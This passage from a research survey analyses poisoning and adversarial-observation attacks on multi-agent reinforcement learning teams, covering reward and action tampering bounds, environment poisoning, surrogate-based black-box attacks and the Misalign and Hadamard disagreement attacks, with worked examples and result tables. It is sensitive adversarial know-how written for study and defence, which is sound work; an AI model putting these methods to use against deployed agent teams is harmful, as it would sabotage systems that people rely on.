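$$\text{Cost} = \sum_{k,h,i} \Big( \mathbb{1}[\tilde a_{i,h}^k \neq a_{i,h}^k] + |\tilde r_{i,h}^k - r_{i,h}^k| \Big), \qquad \text{Loss} = \sum_{k,h,i} \mathbb{1}[a_{i,h}^k \neq \pi^\dagger_{i,h}(s_h^k)]$$

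The cost is the number of actions the attacker replaces plus the total amount by which it changes rewards. The loss is the number of times an agent chooses something other than the target action, even if the attacker then replaces that choice. An attacker therefore can't keep the loss low by overriding the agents forever without teaching them to choose the target action.

An attack is successful if its loss grows more slowly than $T$, and both successful and efficient if its cost does too. The share of steps at which an efficient attacker has to interfere therefore shrinks towards zero. Liu and Lai use "white-box" to mean that the attacker knows the game's rewards and transitions, not the policies' weights. They prove that even with this knowledge, an attacker who can change only actions or only rewards can't always be both efficient and successful. The proofs cover attacks that depend only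 on the current situation.

#### A target that altered actions cannot teach cheaply

In their first example, two agents each choose once between cooperating and defecting, and both receive the same reward.

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 1 | 0.5 |
| Agent 1 defects | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The attacker wants both agents to defect, which is the worst outcome. By swapping actions, it can give one cell of the table the reward of another cell, or a mixture of the rewards of several. It can't lower any cell's reward below 0.1.

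For the agents to abandon mutual cooperation, at least one of them must gain by switching to defection. The agents must not settle on the resulting mixed outcome, where one cooperates and the other defects. The defector would lose by switching back, so the cooperator must gain by defecting too. This means mutual defection must give a higher reward than the mixed outcome by some margin $\epsilon$. The mixed outcome gives a reward of at least 0.1, so mutual defection must give more than $0.1 + \epsilon$, but its true reward is only 0.1. The attacker must therefore keep interfering even when both agents are already defecting, as it wants.

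With a margin of 0.09, for instance, it could turn mutual defection into mutual cooperation at 10% of the steps, because $0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 1 = 0.19$. Over a million steps, it would replace 200,000 actions, and this number grows in proportion to $T$.

Altering rewards is an easy attack in this game. The attacker can report a reward of 0 for mutual cooperation and 0.05 to both agents when only one defects, and leave the reward of 0.1 for mutual defection unchanged. Each agent then receives 0.05 more by defecting, whatever the other does. Once both have learned to defect, the attacker no longer has to alter any rewards, because the reward they receive is the true one.

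#### A target that altered rewards cannot teach cheaply

Reward attacks fail in a second game, which has two steps. If both agents defect at the first step, they receive 0.2 and have a 90% chance of moving to a poor state, where defecting together pays 0.1. After any other choice, they have a 90% chance of moving to a rich state, where defecting together pays 0.9. The attacker again wants both to defect throughout, which is worth

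$$0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.38.$$

If one agent cooperates at the first step and defects at the second, it can expect $0.1 \times 0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.82$ from the second step alone. Cooperating at the first step would therefore look better even if the attacker reported a reward of 0 for it. The attacker has to change the rewards that the agents receive while following the target, for as long as they keep playing. The smallest change on average is to cut the rich state's reward of 0.9 to 0.35. Agents on the target path reach that state in one episode out of ten, so this lowers each agent's reward by an average of 0.055 per episode.

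This limit holds only if the attacker keeps the average rewards between 0 and 1. Reporting −2 for every unwanted action would work with little tampering, but a simple range check would expose it. Both games give both agents the same rewards, so the limits also apply to cooperative teams.

Liu and Lai also describe a condition under which altering actions alone is enough. The condition is that in every state, some joint action is worse for all the agents than the target action, so the attacker can use it as a punishment. When an agent deviates from the target, the attacker carries out either the target action or the punishment, and the target is more likely the more agents complied. In a cooperative team, the condition fails if the target is the behaviour with the lowest possible return, because no worse action is available as a punishment. The method is therefore not guaranteed to work for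 an attacker that wants to cause the greatest damage.

#### Using both channels

An attacker that can alter both actions and rewards doesn't need to know anything about the game or the learning algorithm if it is given the target policy. When an agent chooses an action other than the target action, the attacker replaces it with the target action and reports a reward of 0. Otherwise, the attacker does nothing.

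Straying then leads to the same next states as complying, so an agent can't gain by steering the game towards a rich state. Only the reward differs. It is 0 for straying and on average at least $R_{\min}$ for complying when the others comply too, where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest average reward that any agent earns at any step under the target policy. The bounds are

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{Loss}] \le \frac{m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{Cost}] \le \frac{2m\,\mathcal{R}(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

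$\mathcal{R}(T)$ bounds each agent's regret, the reward it missed during training compared with the best single policy in hindsight. With a good learning algorithm, regret grows more slowly than $T$, and so do the attacker's loss and cost. With two agents, $R_{\min} = 0.1$ and a regret of $\sqrt{T}$, the cost is at most 40,000 over a million steps and 400,000 over a hundred million. The attack cost is therefore lower against better learners, much as Yao and colleagues found.

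An attacker without a target policy can look for one first. It overrides every action to explore the game and reports a reward of 1 for everything so that the agents learn nothing in the meantime. Against V-learning, an algorithm in which each agent learns separately, exploring for $K^{2/3}$ episodes keeps both loss and cost to the order of $K^{2/3}$. In simulations of ten million episodes, the cost of the mixed attack on the two-step game grew more slowly than $T$, while the cost of altering only actions or only rewards grew in proportion to $T$. In a game with three can-collecting robots, the exploring attacker did nearly as well as one that had the target from the start. These games have three and eight states, so they are far smaller than StarCraft.

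The guarantee suits cooperative teams less well than the other cases the theory covers. It requires the target policy to earn a positive reward at every step. If the target is for a warehouse team never to deliver, the team earns 0, and the attacker can't make any other behaviour look worse without using rewards outside the normal range. The attack also gives zero rewards only to the agents that deviate from the target. If two agents learn separately from one shared reward, and the attacker sets it to 0 whenever either deviates, they may never learn the target, because when both are deviating, neither gains by complying alone.

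### Poisoning a recorded game

Some teams learn from a fixed record of past play instead of by playing. Wu, McMahan and colleagues (2023), in *Reward-Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, let an attacker edit the rewards in that record before the learners see it. They use a small game to show why the attacker shouldn't treat the learners one at a time. Each cell gives learner 1's reward, then learner 2's.

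| | Learner 2 plays 1 | Learner 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Learner 1 plays 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Learner 1 plays 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The attacker wants both learners to play action 1. Each learner already earns 1 more by playing it, whatever the other does, so the attacker doesn't need to change any rewards. An attacker using a single-agent method ignores the other learner's action and sees only that action 1 has paid 3 or 1, while action 2 has paid 2 or 0. Suppose the record contains one round for each outcome where the learners' actions match and nine for each outcome where they differ. Action 1 then averages 1.2 and action 2 averages 1.8, so the attacker would unnecessarily change each learner's rewards by a total of more than 6 to raise action 1's average above action 2's.

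The learners in this game have different rewards, but the same waste can occur in a team. If both learners received learner 1's rewards, learner 1's record would be the same.

Wu and colleagues instead find the smallest total change that makes the target action best for each learner, whatever the others do. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently. Learners that never choose a dominated action will then follow the target, whichever algorithm they use. The record must include every joint action in every state, or the attack will fail on some learners. This is hard to achieve for a large team, because each added member multiplies the number of joint actions.

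### Tasks that resist poisoning

*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) identifies exactly which tasks an attacker can poison with little tampering, though only for a single agent. It considers linear Markov decision processes, where the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in a list of features $\phi(s,a)$ describing each state and action. The attacker looks for false reward weights $\theta^\dagger$ that leave the reward for every target action unchanged and make the target better than every alternative by a margin $\epsilon$. Solving a convex optimisation problem gives the largest achievable margin, $\epsilon^*$. If $\epsilon^*$ is positive, the attacker can succeed with an amount of tampering that grows more slowly than the length of training. Otherwise, the tampering required grows in proportion to the length of training, even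 against a standard algorithm with no defences.

Shared features limit the attacker because changing one action's reward also changes the rewards of others. Suppose a vehicle's reward is 0.4 times its speed, and an attacker wants it to drive at half speed. If the attacker leaves the reward for half speed unchanged, the weight stays at 0.4 and full speed still earns twice the reward. If full speed had a separate feature, the attacker could lower its reward without changing the reward for half speed.

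Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also approximated standard test environments with learned features, and the margin predicted which ones were hard to poison. They don't claim a guarantee for the original environments, which are often not linear. The test could apply to a team with one central learner, one reward and a full view of the state, since such a team can be treated as a single agent. The theorem doesn't cover agents that learn separately or see only part of the state.

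### Changing a learner's surroundings through its partner

A compromised agent is part of its teammates' environment, but it can change that environment only through its actions. *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues, 2023) shows how much weaker this can be than direct tampering. The attacker controls one agent during training and tries to teach the other agent a chosen policy, while changing the controlled agent's normal behaviour as little as possible.

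In one example, the learner earns 1 for matching its partner's action, $a$ or $b$, and 0 for a mismatch. It can also do nothing and earn $r$, which is less than 1. The attacker controls the partner and wants the learner to do nothing. If the partner plays $a$ with probability $q$, the learner can earn the larger of $q$ and $1-q$ by matching, which is at least 1/2. The attack can therefore work only if $r$ is above 1/2 and the partner acts unpredictably. An attacker with access to the rewards would instead raise $r$ above 1.

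An attacker with unlimited control of the rewards can always teach the target policy. Mohammadi and colleagues prove that when an attacker controls only the partner, even deciding whether the target policy can be taught is NP-hard, so no known efficient method works in every case.

A hostile learner can also do harm through the way it experiments. Learning agents vary their actions at random and observe how their reward changes. In *The Deceptive Bandit Problem* (2026), one of two players has a noisy signal of the other's current random variation and adjusts its own variation to match. The resulting bias persists and changes where learning ends up without altering the reward channel. *One4All*, a 2023 paper whose title describes poisoning a cooperative team by manipulating one agent, also seems to belong here, since Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues list it with attacks on observations and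 actions rather than on rewards.

Attacks during training give the other agents a chance to adapt. In *Model and Method*, Wu and colleagues argue that deployment-time attacks may exaggerate the damage because the learners did not encounter an attacker during training.

### Tampering with the environment during training

An attacker that alters the environment can reach every learner with one change. In *Poisoning the Well*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained groups of up to 20 agents to find the shortest path across hilly terrain, where the height difference between neighbouring cells affects a move's chance of success. The attacker watched the agents' behaviour and reshaped the terrain 15 times during training to make them prefer a different path. The researchers knew of no earlier attack that poisoned the environment of several learners at once.

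By the end, the attack's accuracy was roughly 0.8 or higher even in groups of 10 and 20. Accuracy here measures how far the agents had come to prefer the attacker's chosen moves along that path. The larger groups were harder to attack, however. In the setting where agents learned both individually and from one another, the attacker was still changing cell heights by an average of 0.3 to 0.4 at the last step, out of a maximum of 1, compared with less than 0.1 for smaller groups. A single change affects every agent, but it has to work on agents that have learned different things. Each agent had its own reward, so the experiment doesn't show what happens to a team that must cooperate.

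Choi, Cho and Lee (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, propose an attack on walking robots that changes both the environment and the reward. They add a cube to the training arena, and whenever one of the ten robots touches it, all ten receive a reward of 100. Normal walking gives a robot a reward of at most 1 per step, so one touch is worth at least 100 steps of perfect walking by every robot. They describe the attack as physically realisable, but the program that computes the rewards has to count the touch, so the attacker needs access to that program as well as the arena. They have published no measurements of the attack's effect.

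### Tampering with the environment after deployment

Environment attacks, unlike reward attacks, still work on frozen policies. They also bypass redundancy, one of a team's main protections. Suppose three foraging agents of level 1 find an item of level 2. If one agent is hostile and refuses to lift, the other two can still collect the item. If someone raises the item to level 4, the three cannot lift it together, even though all are honest and see the new level correctly. In a warehouse, a compromised robot can block an aisle only while it stands there, but a door that someone locks stays closed to every robot after that person leaves.

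Changing the environment's state is an additional power, but not always a greater one. A compromised agent can withhold its own work, while an outsider who changes the state may be unable to stop the agent from working. In McMahan and colleagues' lava grid, changing the state did less harm than changing actions.

How easily an attacker could get this power depends on what it has to change. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls full control over the environment an impractical assumption, because hacking into it would take too much time and computing power. That objection is fair if the attacker is assumed to be able to rewrite any part of the state at every step, but it is weaker if the attacker only leaves a pallet in an aisle.

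There is little evidence on cooperative teams. Guo and colleagues list the environment's dynamics as part of a team's task but tested attacks only on observations, rewards and actions. Li and colleagues' large 2025 comparison does include changed environments.

Measuring the damage also requires a baseline that isn't needed for the other channels. When the item's level rises to 4, the return falls to zero, but no policy could have prevented this, so the fall doesn't measure the team's robustness. A fair test would train a second team in the altered environment and compare the two teams' returns there. The difference is the loss that better preparation could have avoided.

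## What the attacker knows when preparing the attack

An attacker who wants to lower a team's reward by altering observations has to find out which actions would hurt the team and which altered inputs would make an agent choose them. Knowing the policies' weights helps only with finding the inputs. Lin and colleagues had the weights of their StarCraft agent, but they still had to train an adversarial policy to learn which actions to aim for. An attacker without the weights has to find both the actions and the inputs in other ways.

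### From weights down to input sizes

The table lists the kinds of knowledge an attacker might have beforehand, roughly from most to least.

| What the attacker has | What it can build |
|---|---|
| The policies' weights | Exact gradients, which show how each input number affects an agent's choice |
| The training environment | A surrogate policy trained from scratch; if the real team plays there too, a hostile policy trained against it |
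| Queries to the policies | Estimated gradients, or labels for training a surrogate |
| Recorded observations and actions | A surrogate that imitates the recorded choices |
| Recorded observations alone | A model of how observations change over time, or how they fit together across agents |
| The sizes and ranges of the inputs | Random noise, or a fixed pattern of changes |

Most of these form a chain. An attacker with the weights can run the policies itself instead of querying them, and an attacker who can query the policies can find the action for any observation it has recorded. The training environment doesn't fit neatly into this chain, because a simulator without the deployed policies shows nothing about how they behave, while recordings show their behavior but don't let the attacker try anything out.

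Queries can replace gradients, at a price. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, separates score-based methods, which use the scores that the policy returns, from decision-based methods, which use only its final choice. In the simplest score-based method, the attacker nudges one input number up and down by a small amount $h$ and compares the results:

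$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x_k} \approx \frac{J(x + h e_k) - J(x - h e_k)}{2h}$$

Here $J$ is the quantity the attacker wants to change, and $e_k$ is the vector with 1 in position $k$ and 0 elsewhere. Estimating the gradient this way takes two queries per input number, so one gradient for a StarCraft agent with 96 inputs takes 192 queries, and the attacker needs a new gradient whenever the observation changes. Many published methods differ mainly in how they reduce the number of queries. Decision-based methods get less information from each query, because a small change to the input usually leaves the chosen action the same.

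### Why a surrogate policy carries over

A surrogate is a policy that the attacker trains and attacks in place of the target, hoping that an altered input that misleads the surrogate will also mislead the target. Huang, Papernot and colleagues tested this in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) on policies that play four Atari games. They trained several policies for each game with three learning algorithms, computed altered screens using one policy's gradients, and fed those screens to another policy.

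Attacks computed on the target did the most damage. Attacks computed on surrogates trained with the same algorithm but different random starting weights did less, and those computed on surrogates trained with a different algorithm did the least, although they still lowered scores considerably in most games. These differences nearly disappeared for most combinations of game and algorithm when the attacker changed a few pixels by a large amount instead of every pixel by a little.

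The fast gradient sign method gives some idea of why this works, since it uses only the sign of each gradient. With the real weights, it shifts a linear model's output by $\epsilon m n$. If all the weights have the same size $m$ and the surrogate has the right sign for a share $q$ of the $n$ inputs, the shift is

$$(2q - 1)\,\epsilon m n.$$

A surrogate that gets three-quarters of the signs right therefore has half the effect of the real weights, and one that gets half right does no better on average than random noise. The surrogate's weights and scores can differ from the target's, as long as both models respond to the same inputs in the same directions.

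Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019), in *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, took this further. They argued that a stand-in model need not be a policy at all, provided its task is related closely enough to the target's that both use the input in similar ways. Their attacker can alter the Atari screens but cannot play the games. It can only eavesdrop, and what it overhears determines which model it can train:

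- From screens and actions, it trains an "imitator" that predicts the agent's next action.
- From screens and rewards, it trains an "assessor" that predicts how much reward is still to come.
- From screens alone, it trains a "psychic" that predicts the next screen.

The imitators did about as much damage as a surrogate trained in the game itself. The assessors generally needed larger changes to the screen to do the same damage. The psychics usually did less damage, but in Breakout they roughly equalled the imitators. Inkawhich and colleagues attribute this to Breakout's predictability. What moves on the screen depends on the agent's own actions, so a model that predicts the next screen has in effect learned the agent's policy. In other games, much of the movement is unrelated to the agent.

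A transferred attack can also seem more effective than it is, because noise alone may do a lot of harm. Inkawhich and colleagues found that small random changes badly hurt ordinary Atari agents, so they trained their target agents on noisy screens before attacking them. The attack in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (2019) predicts a sequence of the agent's future actions and uses the predictions to build altered inputs. These inputs transferred well, but they lowered the agents' scores no more than random Gaussian noise did. Their one advantage over noise was that they could make an agent misbehave at a chosen future time.

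#### What losing the weights costs

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much an attack on a real robot weakens when the attacker lacks the policy's weights. The target was a single policy trained to drive a small vehicle around an indoor track while exceeding a speed limit in no more than 5% of steps. The attacker prepares using recordings of safe driving and a matching environment in which to train its own driving policy, without querying the target.

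From these the attacker learns three models. The first scores how much a situation resembles those the attacker's own driver gets into rather than those in the recordings, as a rough measure of danger. The second predicts the next observation from the current one and an action. The third is the attacker's own driver, which it uses as the surrogate. The attacker then looks for a small change to the observation that would make the surrogate drive towards a dangerous situation.

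The table compares this attack with one designed only to change the vehicle's action as much as possible. Each figure is the average share of a 300-step drive in which the vehicle broke the speed limit, turned faster than a threshold the researchers added for scoring, or had already left the track.

| What the attack aims for | Gradients from the surrogate | Gradients from the real policy |
|---|---|---|
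| Danger, as learned from recordings | 65.2% | 81.9% |
| The largest change in action | 34.7% | 83.9% |

The figure was 9.0% without an attack and 8.0% with random noise of the same size. When the attacker had the weights, the attack designed only to change the action and the attack aimed at danger did about equal harm. Without the weights, the first lost 49 percentage points and the second lost 17. The 17-point loss is too small to distinguish from chance, given only five drives with the real policy's gradients. Still, the results suggest that an attacker who knows what to aim for can succeed with a less accurate copy of the policy.

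In simulation, Fan and colleagues gave the attacker 20 recorded episodes for each of five tasks. The attack did more harm than random changes in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. Across 11 pairs of separately trained policies, an attack prepared with another policy's recordings typically did as much harm as one prepared with the target policy's own (median ratio 1.03). Keeping a deployed policy's logs secret therefore offers limited protection if anyone has published logs of another safe policy for the same task. These results are all for single agents, but an attacker on a team must also work out how the agents' actions combine.

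### Papers use "white-box" and "black-box" for different things

Huang and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one that lacks the target's weights but can use its training environment. In one version, the attacker also knows the target's learning algorithm, hyperparameters and network architecture. Other papers define the term differently.

Liu and Lai define a white-box attacker, which knows the game's rewards and transitions, and grey-box and black-box attackers, which don't. The grey-box attacker starts out knowing which policy it wants the agents to learn. The black-box attacker starts with only its own reward function and has to work out which policy would maximise it. None of these definitions involves the agents' weights.

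In *Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Multi-Agent by Adaptive Perturbation*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe AdapAM, an attack on multi-agent teams in a "strict black-box setting", where the attacker can access only the team's observations and corresponding actions, and can alter only the observations. But their threat model also lets the attacker fully control an agent's actions while training the attack, much as a human driver can take over an autonomous car. The attack may not need this power, because its training procedure alters observations and lets the agents choose their own actions. The procedure does need the global state and the team's reward, which are not among the team's observations or actions.

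The 2026 study of safe teams by Zhu, Jiang and Kong has the opposite problem. Its threat model defines white-box access as access to the global state and the agents' algorithms. Taken literally, this gives the attacker less information than Huang and colleagues give the better-informed of their two black-box attackers. But the attack requires the policies' weights and a critic, as Zhu, Jiang and Kong acknowledge when they discuss its limitations.

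| Study | Its label | What the label refers to | What the attacker uses in preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Black-box | No weights | The training environment, sometimes also the algorithm and architecture |
| Liu and Lai | White-, grey- or black-box | Knowledge of the game and of the policy to be taught | Every state, action and reward while the agents learn, with the power to change actions and rewards |
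| Li and colleagues, Adversarial Minority Influence | Black-box | No architectures, weights or gradients | A simulator containing the real frozen team, with the global state and a reward |
| Chen and colleagues, AdapAM | Strict black-box | No architectures or learning algorithm | The team's observations and actions, the global state and the team's reward |
| *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* | White-box | The global state and the algorithms | The policies' weights and a critic |

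Fan and colleagues avoid the labels' ambiguity by listing each requirement separately: gradients, critics, queries, a safety specification, recordings and an environment. They count any use of the target policy as a query, including use during the attacker's training. By that standard, Adversarial Minority Influence and AdapAM both require a great many queries, because the real policies choose actions at every step of the attacker's training. Neither attacker sees any weights, but both need prolonged access to a working copy of the team. An attacker with only recordings of the team could carry out just part of either attack.

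### AdapAM: choosing an agent and imitating it

AdapAM keeps the two-step structure of Lin and colleagues' attack but does not use the weights or attack a fixed agent. At each step, a selection policy picks an agent and a harmful action for it. A second component then searches for a change to that agent's observation that will make it take the action.

The selection policy consists of two networks. One picks the agent $i$ based on the global state, and the other picks the action based on the state and the chosen agent. With eight agents and 14 actions each, there are 112 combinations, but splitting the choice means that neither network chooses among more than 14 options. Both networks learn by trial and error, using the negative of the team's reward. During this training, the attacker applies its altered observations to the real team, so the selection policy learns which choices do harm in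 practice.

To find the altered observation, the attacker trains a surrogate for every agent from recorded observations and actions. It uses adversarial imitation learning, in which one network imitates the agent while another tries to tell the imitation's choices from the real ones. The imitation improves by learning to fool the second network. Using the surrogate's gradients, the attacker then looks for the altered observation $\tilde o$ that minimises

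$$\lVert o - \tilde o \rVert + \max\Big(\max_{a \neq \tilde a} Z(a \mid \tilde o) - Z(\tilde a \mid \tilde o),\; 0\Big),$$

where $Z(a \mid \tilde o)$ is the surrogate's score for action $a$ and $\tilde a$ is the action the attacker wants. The first term keeps the change small. The second is zero once the desired action has the highest score. Chen and colleagues cite a 100% success rate for this method, but such a rate applies to the network whose gradients the attacker uses, which here is the surrogate. They don't report how often the real agents took the desired action.

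AdapAM was tested on teams trained with QMIX in eight environments: four StarCraft maps, two football exercises and two games in which simple particles move to landmarks. The table gives the average reward, with the win rate in brackets where the game has one. All the attacks act at every step.

| Environment | No attack | AdapAM | Random changes to all agents | Direct control of one fixed agent | Lin and colleagues' attack on one fixed agent |
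|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft 1c3s5z | 20 (100%) | 9.02 (0%) | 9.36 (0%) | 12.27 (17%) | 13.68 (25%) |
| StarCraft 8m | 20 (100%) | 9.57 (0%) | 11.08 (6%) | 13.30 (25%) | 14.56 (32%) |
| StarCraft bane_vs_bane | 20 (100%) | 13.21 (22%) | 12.25 (16%) | 15.52 (36%) | 16.02 (43%) |
| StarCraft 27m_vs_30m | 19.24 (94%) | 13.87 (28%) | 13.19 (23%) | 15.68 (39%) | 16.78 (47%) |
| Football, counterattack | 5.21 (100%) | 0.56 (0%) | 0.59 (0%) | 0.95 (5%) | 1.08 (6%) |
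| Football, three against one | 5.43 (100%) | 0.99 (0%) | 1.07 (0%) | 1.37 (16%) | 1.67 (21%) |
| Particles, spread | −547.0 | −1059.5 | −1056.9 | −1006.2 | −968.3 |
| Particles, reference | −9.72 | −38.80 | −37.71 | −36.82 | −35.08 |

AdapAM did the most damage in six of the eight environments. A fifth attack, which searches for important agents and then alters their observations, was never the most damaging. Chen and colleagues also attacked teams trained to withstand attacks. AdapAM did almost as much damage to these teams and was the most damaging attack in the same six environments, although the paper says it was the most damaging in every environment.

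AdapAM did more harm by altering observations than direct control of actions did, and with less knowledge. This doesn't contradict the ordering argument, because the two attacks also differed in which agents they could target. The directly controlled agent was the same one throughout, while AdapAM could switch to whichever agent mattered most at each moment. Although AdapAM alters only one agent's observations at a time, the attacker must be able to reach every agent's sensors. The table therefore doesn't show that a surrogate is as good as the weights, or that false observations are stronger than control.

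The direct-control attack, an implementation of Adversarial Minority Influence, also looks weak. The QMIX team on map 8m still won 25% of its battles, even though the attacker controlled one soldier for the whole battle. With the same map and learning algorithm, the backdoor of Fang and colleagues controlled one soldier for only 20 steps and left its team winning 4.6%. The two studies trained their teams separately, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. However, an attacker with control for the whole battle could in principle do everything the backdoor does, so one hostile soldier could probably push the win rate far below 25%.

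Random changes to the agents' inputs need almost no knowledge. When they reached all the agents, they did nearly as much harm as AdapAM, and more on the two maps with the largest teams. However, the largest change to any input was between 0.31 and 0.40 for the random attack, compared with 0.10 to 0.19 for AdapAM. AdapAM was also harder to detect. Chen and colleagues tested both attacks against a detector that looks for abnormal actions. Its F1 score, which is 1 if it finds every attack and raises no false alarms, was 0.36 to 0.71 for AdapAM and 0.82 to 0.92 for the random changes. AdapAM's recordings, surrogates and long training against the real team therefore mainly allow it to do similar harm with smaller changes to fewer agents.

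### Attacking agreement instead of actions

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker with too little information to train a surrogate policy. The attacker cannot query the agents' policies and has no access to their actions, rewards, weights or training environment. It therefore can't work out which actions are harmful or how to cause them, so it tries to make the agents disagree about what they see, on the theory that agents who see different things will coordinate badly. StarCraft units, for instance, do best when they all shoot at the weakest enemy, which requires them to agree on which enemy that is.

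#### Misalign

The Misalign attack requires recordings of what all the agents observed at the same moments. The attacker trains a network $f_\theta$ to predict each agent's observation $o_i$ from the observations of all the others, written $o_{-i}$, by minimising the average error

$$\mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o}; \theta) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i} \lVert f_\theta(o_{-i}) - o_i \rVert_2^2.$$

The error is low when the agents' observations fit together. Once the network is trained, the attacker freezes it and looks for the changes $\boldsymbol\delta$ that make the observations fit together as badly as possible:

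$$\max_{\boldsymbol\delta}\; \mathcal{L}(\mathbf{o} + \boldsymbol\delta; \theta) \quad \text{with every change at most } \epsilon \text{ in size.}$$

Suppose two agents see a target at position 5, and the network has learned that they always see the same number. If the attacker raises both readings by 0.2, they still agree and the error stays at zero. If the attacker raises one by 0.2 and lowers the other by 0.2, the agents see the target at 5.2 and 4.8, and the error is $0.4^2 = 0.16$. Misalign therefore searches for changes that make the agents' readings differ. If the attacker can alter only one reading, the difference is 0.2 and the error is 0.04, a quarter as large.

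Misalign takes its gradients from the prediction network, not from a copy of any policy. In this it resembles the psychic model of Inkawhich and colleagues, which also learned from observations alone. The psychic model learned how one agent's observations follow each other in time, whereas Misalign learns how several agents' observations match at a single moment.

Misalign should be less effective when the agents' views overlap little, because the network then has less to learn. In a warehouse, the attack did grow more effective as the robots' field of view widened from three squares across to seven.

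#### Hadamard

The second attacker cannot read any observations. It knows only how many agents there are, how many numbers each observation contains and what range they can take. To push the agents apart without knowing what they see, it adds a different pattern of changes to each agent's observation and makes the patterns mutually orthogonal:

$$\delta_i^{\mathsf T} \delta_j = 0 \;\text{ for all } i \neq j, \qquad \lVert \delta_i \rVert_\infty \le \epsilon.$$

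Two patterns are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Opposite patterns would separate two agents further, but three or more patterns can't all be opposite to one another. The attacker takes the patterns from a Hadamard matrix, a square table of 1s and −1s in which every row is orthogonal to every other, and multiplies them by the budget:

$$\boldsymbol\delta = \epsilon \tilde{\mathbf{H}},$$

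where $\tilde{\mathbf{H}}$ contains one row per agent. Each non-zero change then uses the full budget.

As an example, take four agents that all correctly see the same four numbers, 3, 5, 7 and 2, and a budget of 0.2.

| Agent | Row of the matrix | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 3.2, 5.2, 7.2, 2.2 |
| 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 3.2, 4.8, 7.2, 1.8 |
| 3 | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 3.2, 5.2, 6.8, 1.8 |
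| 4 | 1, −1, −1, 1 | 3.2, 4.8, 6.8, 2.2 |

For agents 2 and 3, the products are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which sum to zero. Any two of the four agents now agree on exactly two numbers and differ by 0.4 on the other two. All four still agree on the first number, which is wrong for everyone by the same amount.

Andam and colleagues use a construction that produces matrices whose size is a power of two. If an observation has some other length, the attacker uses the largest power of two that fits and leaves the remaining inputs unchanged. Their three-agent foraging tasks have 15 inputs, so the attack changes eight of them. On the StarCraft map 10m_vs_11m, it changes 64 of 105.

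Random signs also make two agents agree on about half their inputs, and the share gets closer to half as observations get longer. We might therefore expect the Hadamard pattern to have a clear advantage over random signs only when observations are short. The foraging and StarCraft results fit this, but the warehouse results don't. Hadamard consistently did better than noise there, even though the robots have between 71 and 351 inputs. Orthogonality therefore can't fully explain how well the attack works.

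#### Results on 22 tasks

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on ten foraging tasks, six warehouse tasks and six StarCraft maps, mostly against teams trained with MAPPO. They compared the two attacks with one that uses the weights, one that uses an imitation surrogate, and the most harmful of several kinds of random noise.

In six of the ten foraging tasks, one of the new attacks matched or beat the imitation attack. In the warehouse, the new attacks came close to it in all but one task. In StarCraft, Misalign beat the imitation attack at many budgets on every map except one, and on two maps it came very close to the attack that used the weights. Hadamard improved little on noise on three of the six maps.

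The result of the comparison with imitation is less surprising given that the surrogate learned from only 5,000 steps of play, since imitating a policy well can take far more data. Inkawhich and colleagues trained their surrogate by filling a buffer with 100,000 examples at a time. Misalign seems to need less data. It was effective with observations from 1,000 steps, and using more, up to 100,000 steps, did not consistently improve it. An attacker with only a short recording may therefore do better with Misalign than with a surrogate, but we can't tell from these results which would work better if both had plenty of data.

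Misalign can also cause harm that the return may not show. In foraging, a confused team may still collect all the food but take much longer, which wastes a real team's time and energy. The largest increase in episode length was 285%, in a fully observable task at the largest budget, 0.75. At a budget of 0.1, episodes in the ten foraging tasks ranged from about 6% shorter to 34% longer than normal.

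### Little knowledge, wide reach

In the main results for Misalign and Hadamard, the attacker alters every agent's observations. These attacks rely on access to many agents instead of knowledge of their policies, and they weaken when they alter fewer agents. Misalign stayed strong as long as it altered at least half of the agents. Hadamard, which picked its agents at random in this test, weakened faster.

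Counting the pairs of agents that still agree suggests why half is enough. Suppose ten agents all see the same thing and the attacker alters what some of them see, differently for each. Only the unaltered agents still agree with one another. If the attacker alters five, 10 of the 45 pairs still agree, or 22%. If it alters one, the other nine agents still agree, which is 36 of the 45 pairs, or 80%. An attack that works by creating disagreement is therefore likely to have little effect when it reaches only one agent, unless the others depend on that agent in particular.

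In some tests, Andam and colleagues altered a single agent, using the Misalign network to choose it and then applying a Hadamard pattern to it. The network picks the agent whose observation it predicts best, on the reasoning that the team most agrees on this agent's information. The table shows how much further the return fell than when the Hadamard pattern was applied to a random agent, in percentage points of the unattacked return. A positive number means that the chosen agent was a worse target than a random one.

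| Task | Agents | Smallest budget shown | Middle | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging, sight of one square | 3 | −6.01 | −0.96 | −19.24 |
| Foraging, sight of two squares | 3 | −0.93 | +3.15 | +1.88 |
| Foraging, sight of two squares, all must help | 3 | 0 | −3.84 | −3.84 |
| Warehouse, tiny | 4 | +0.22 | −0.37 | −4.50 |
| Warehouse, small | 4 | −9.80 | −6.71 | −2.35 |

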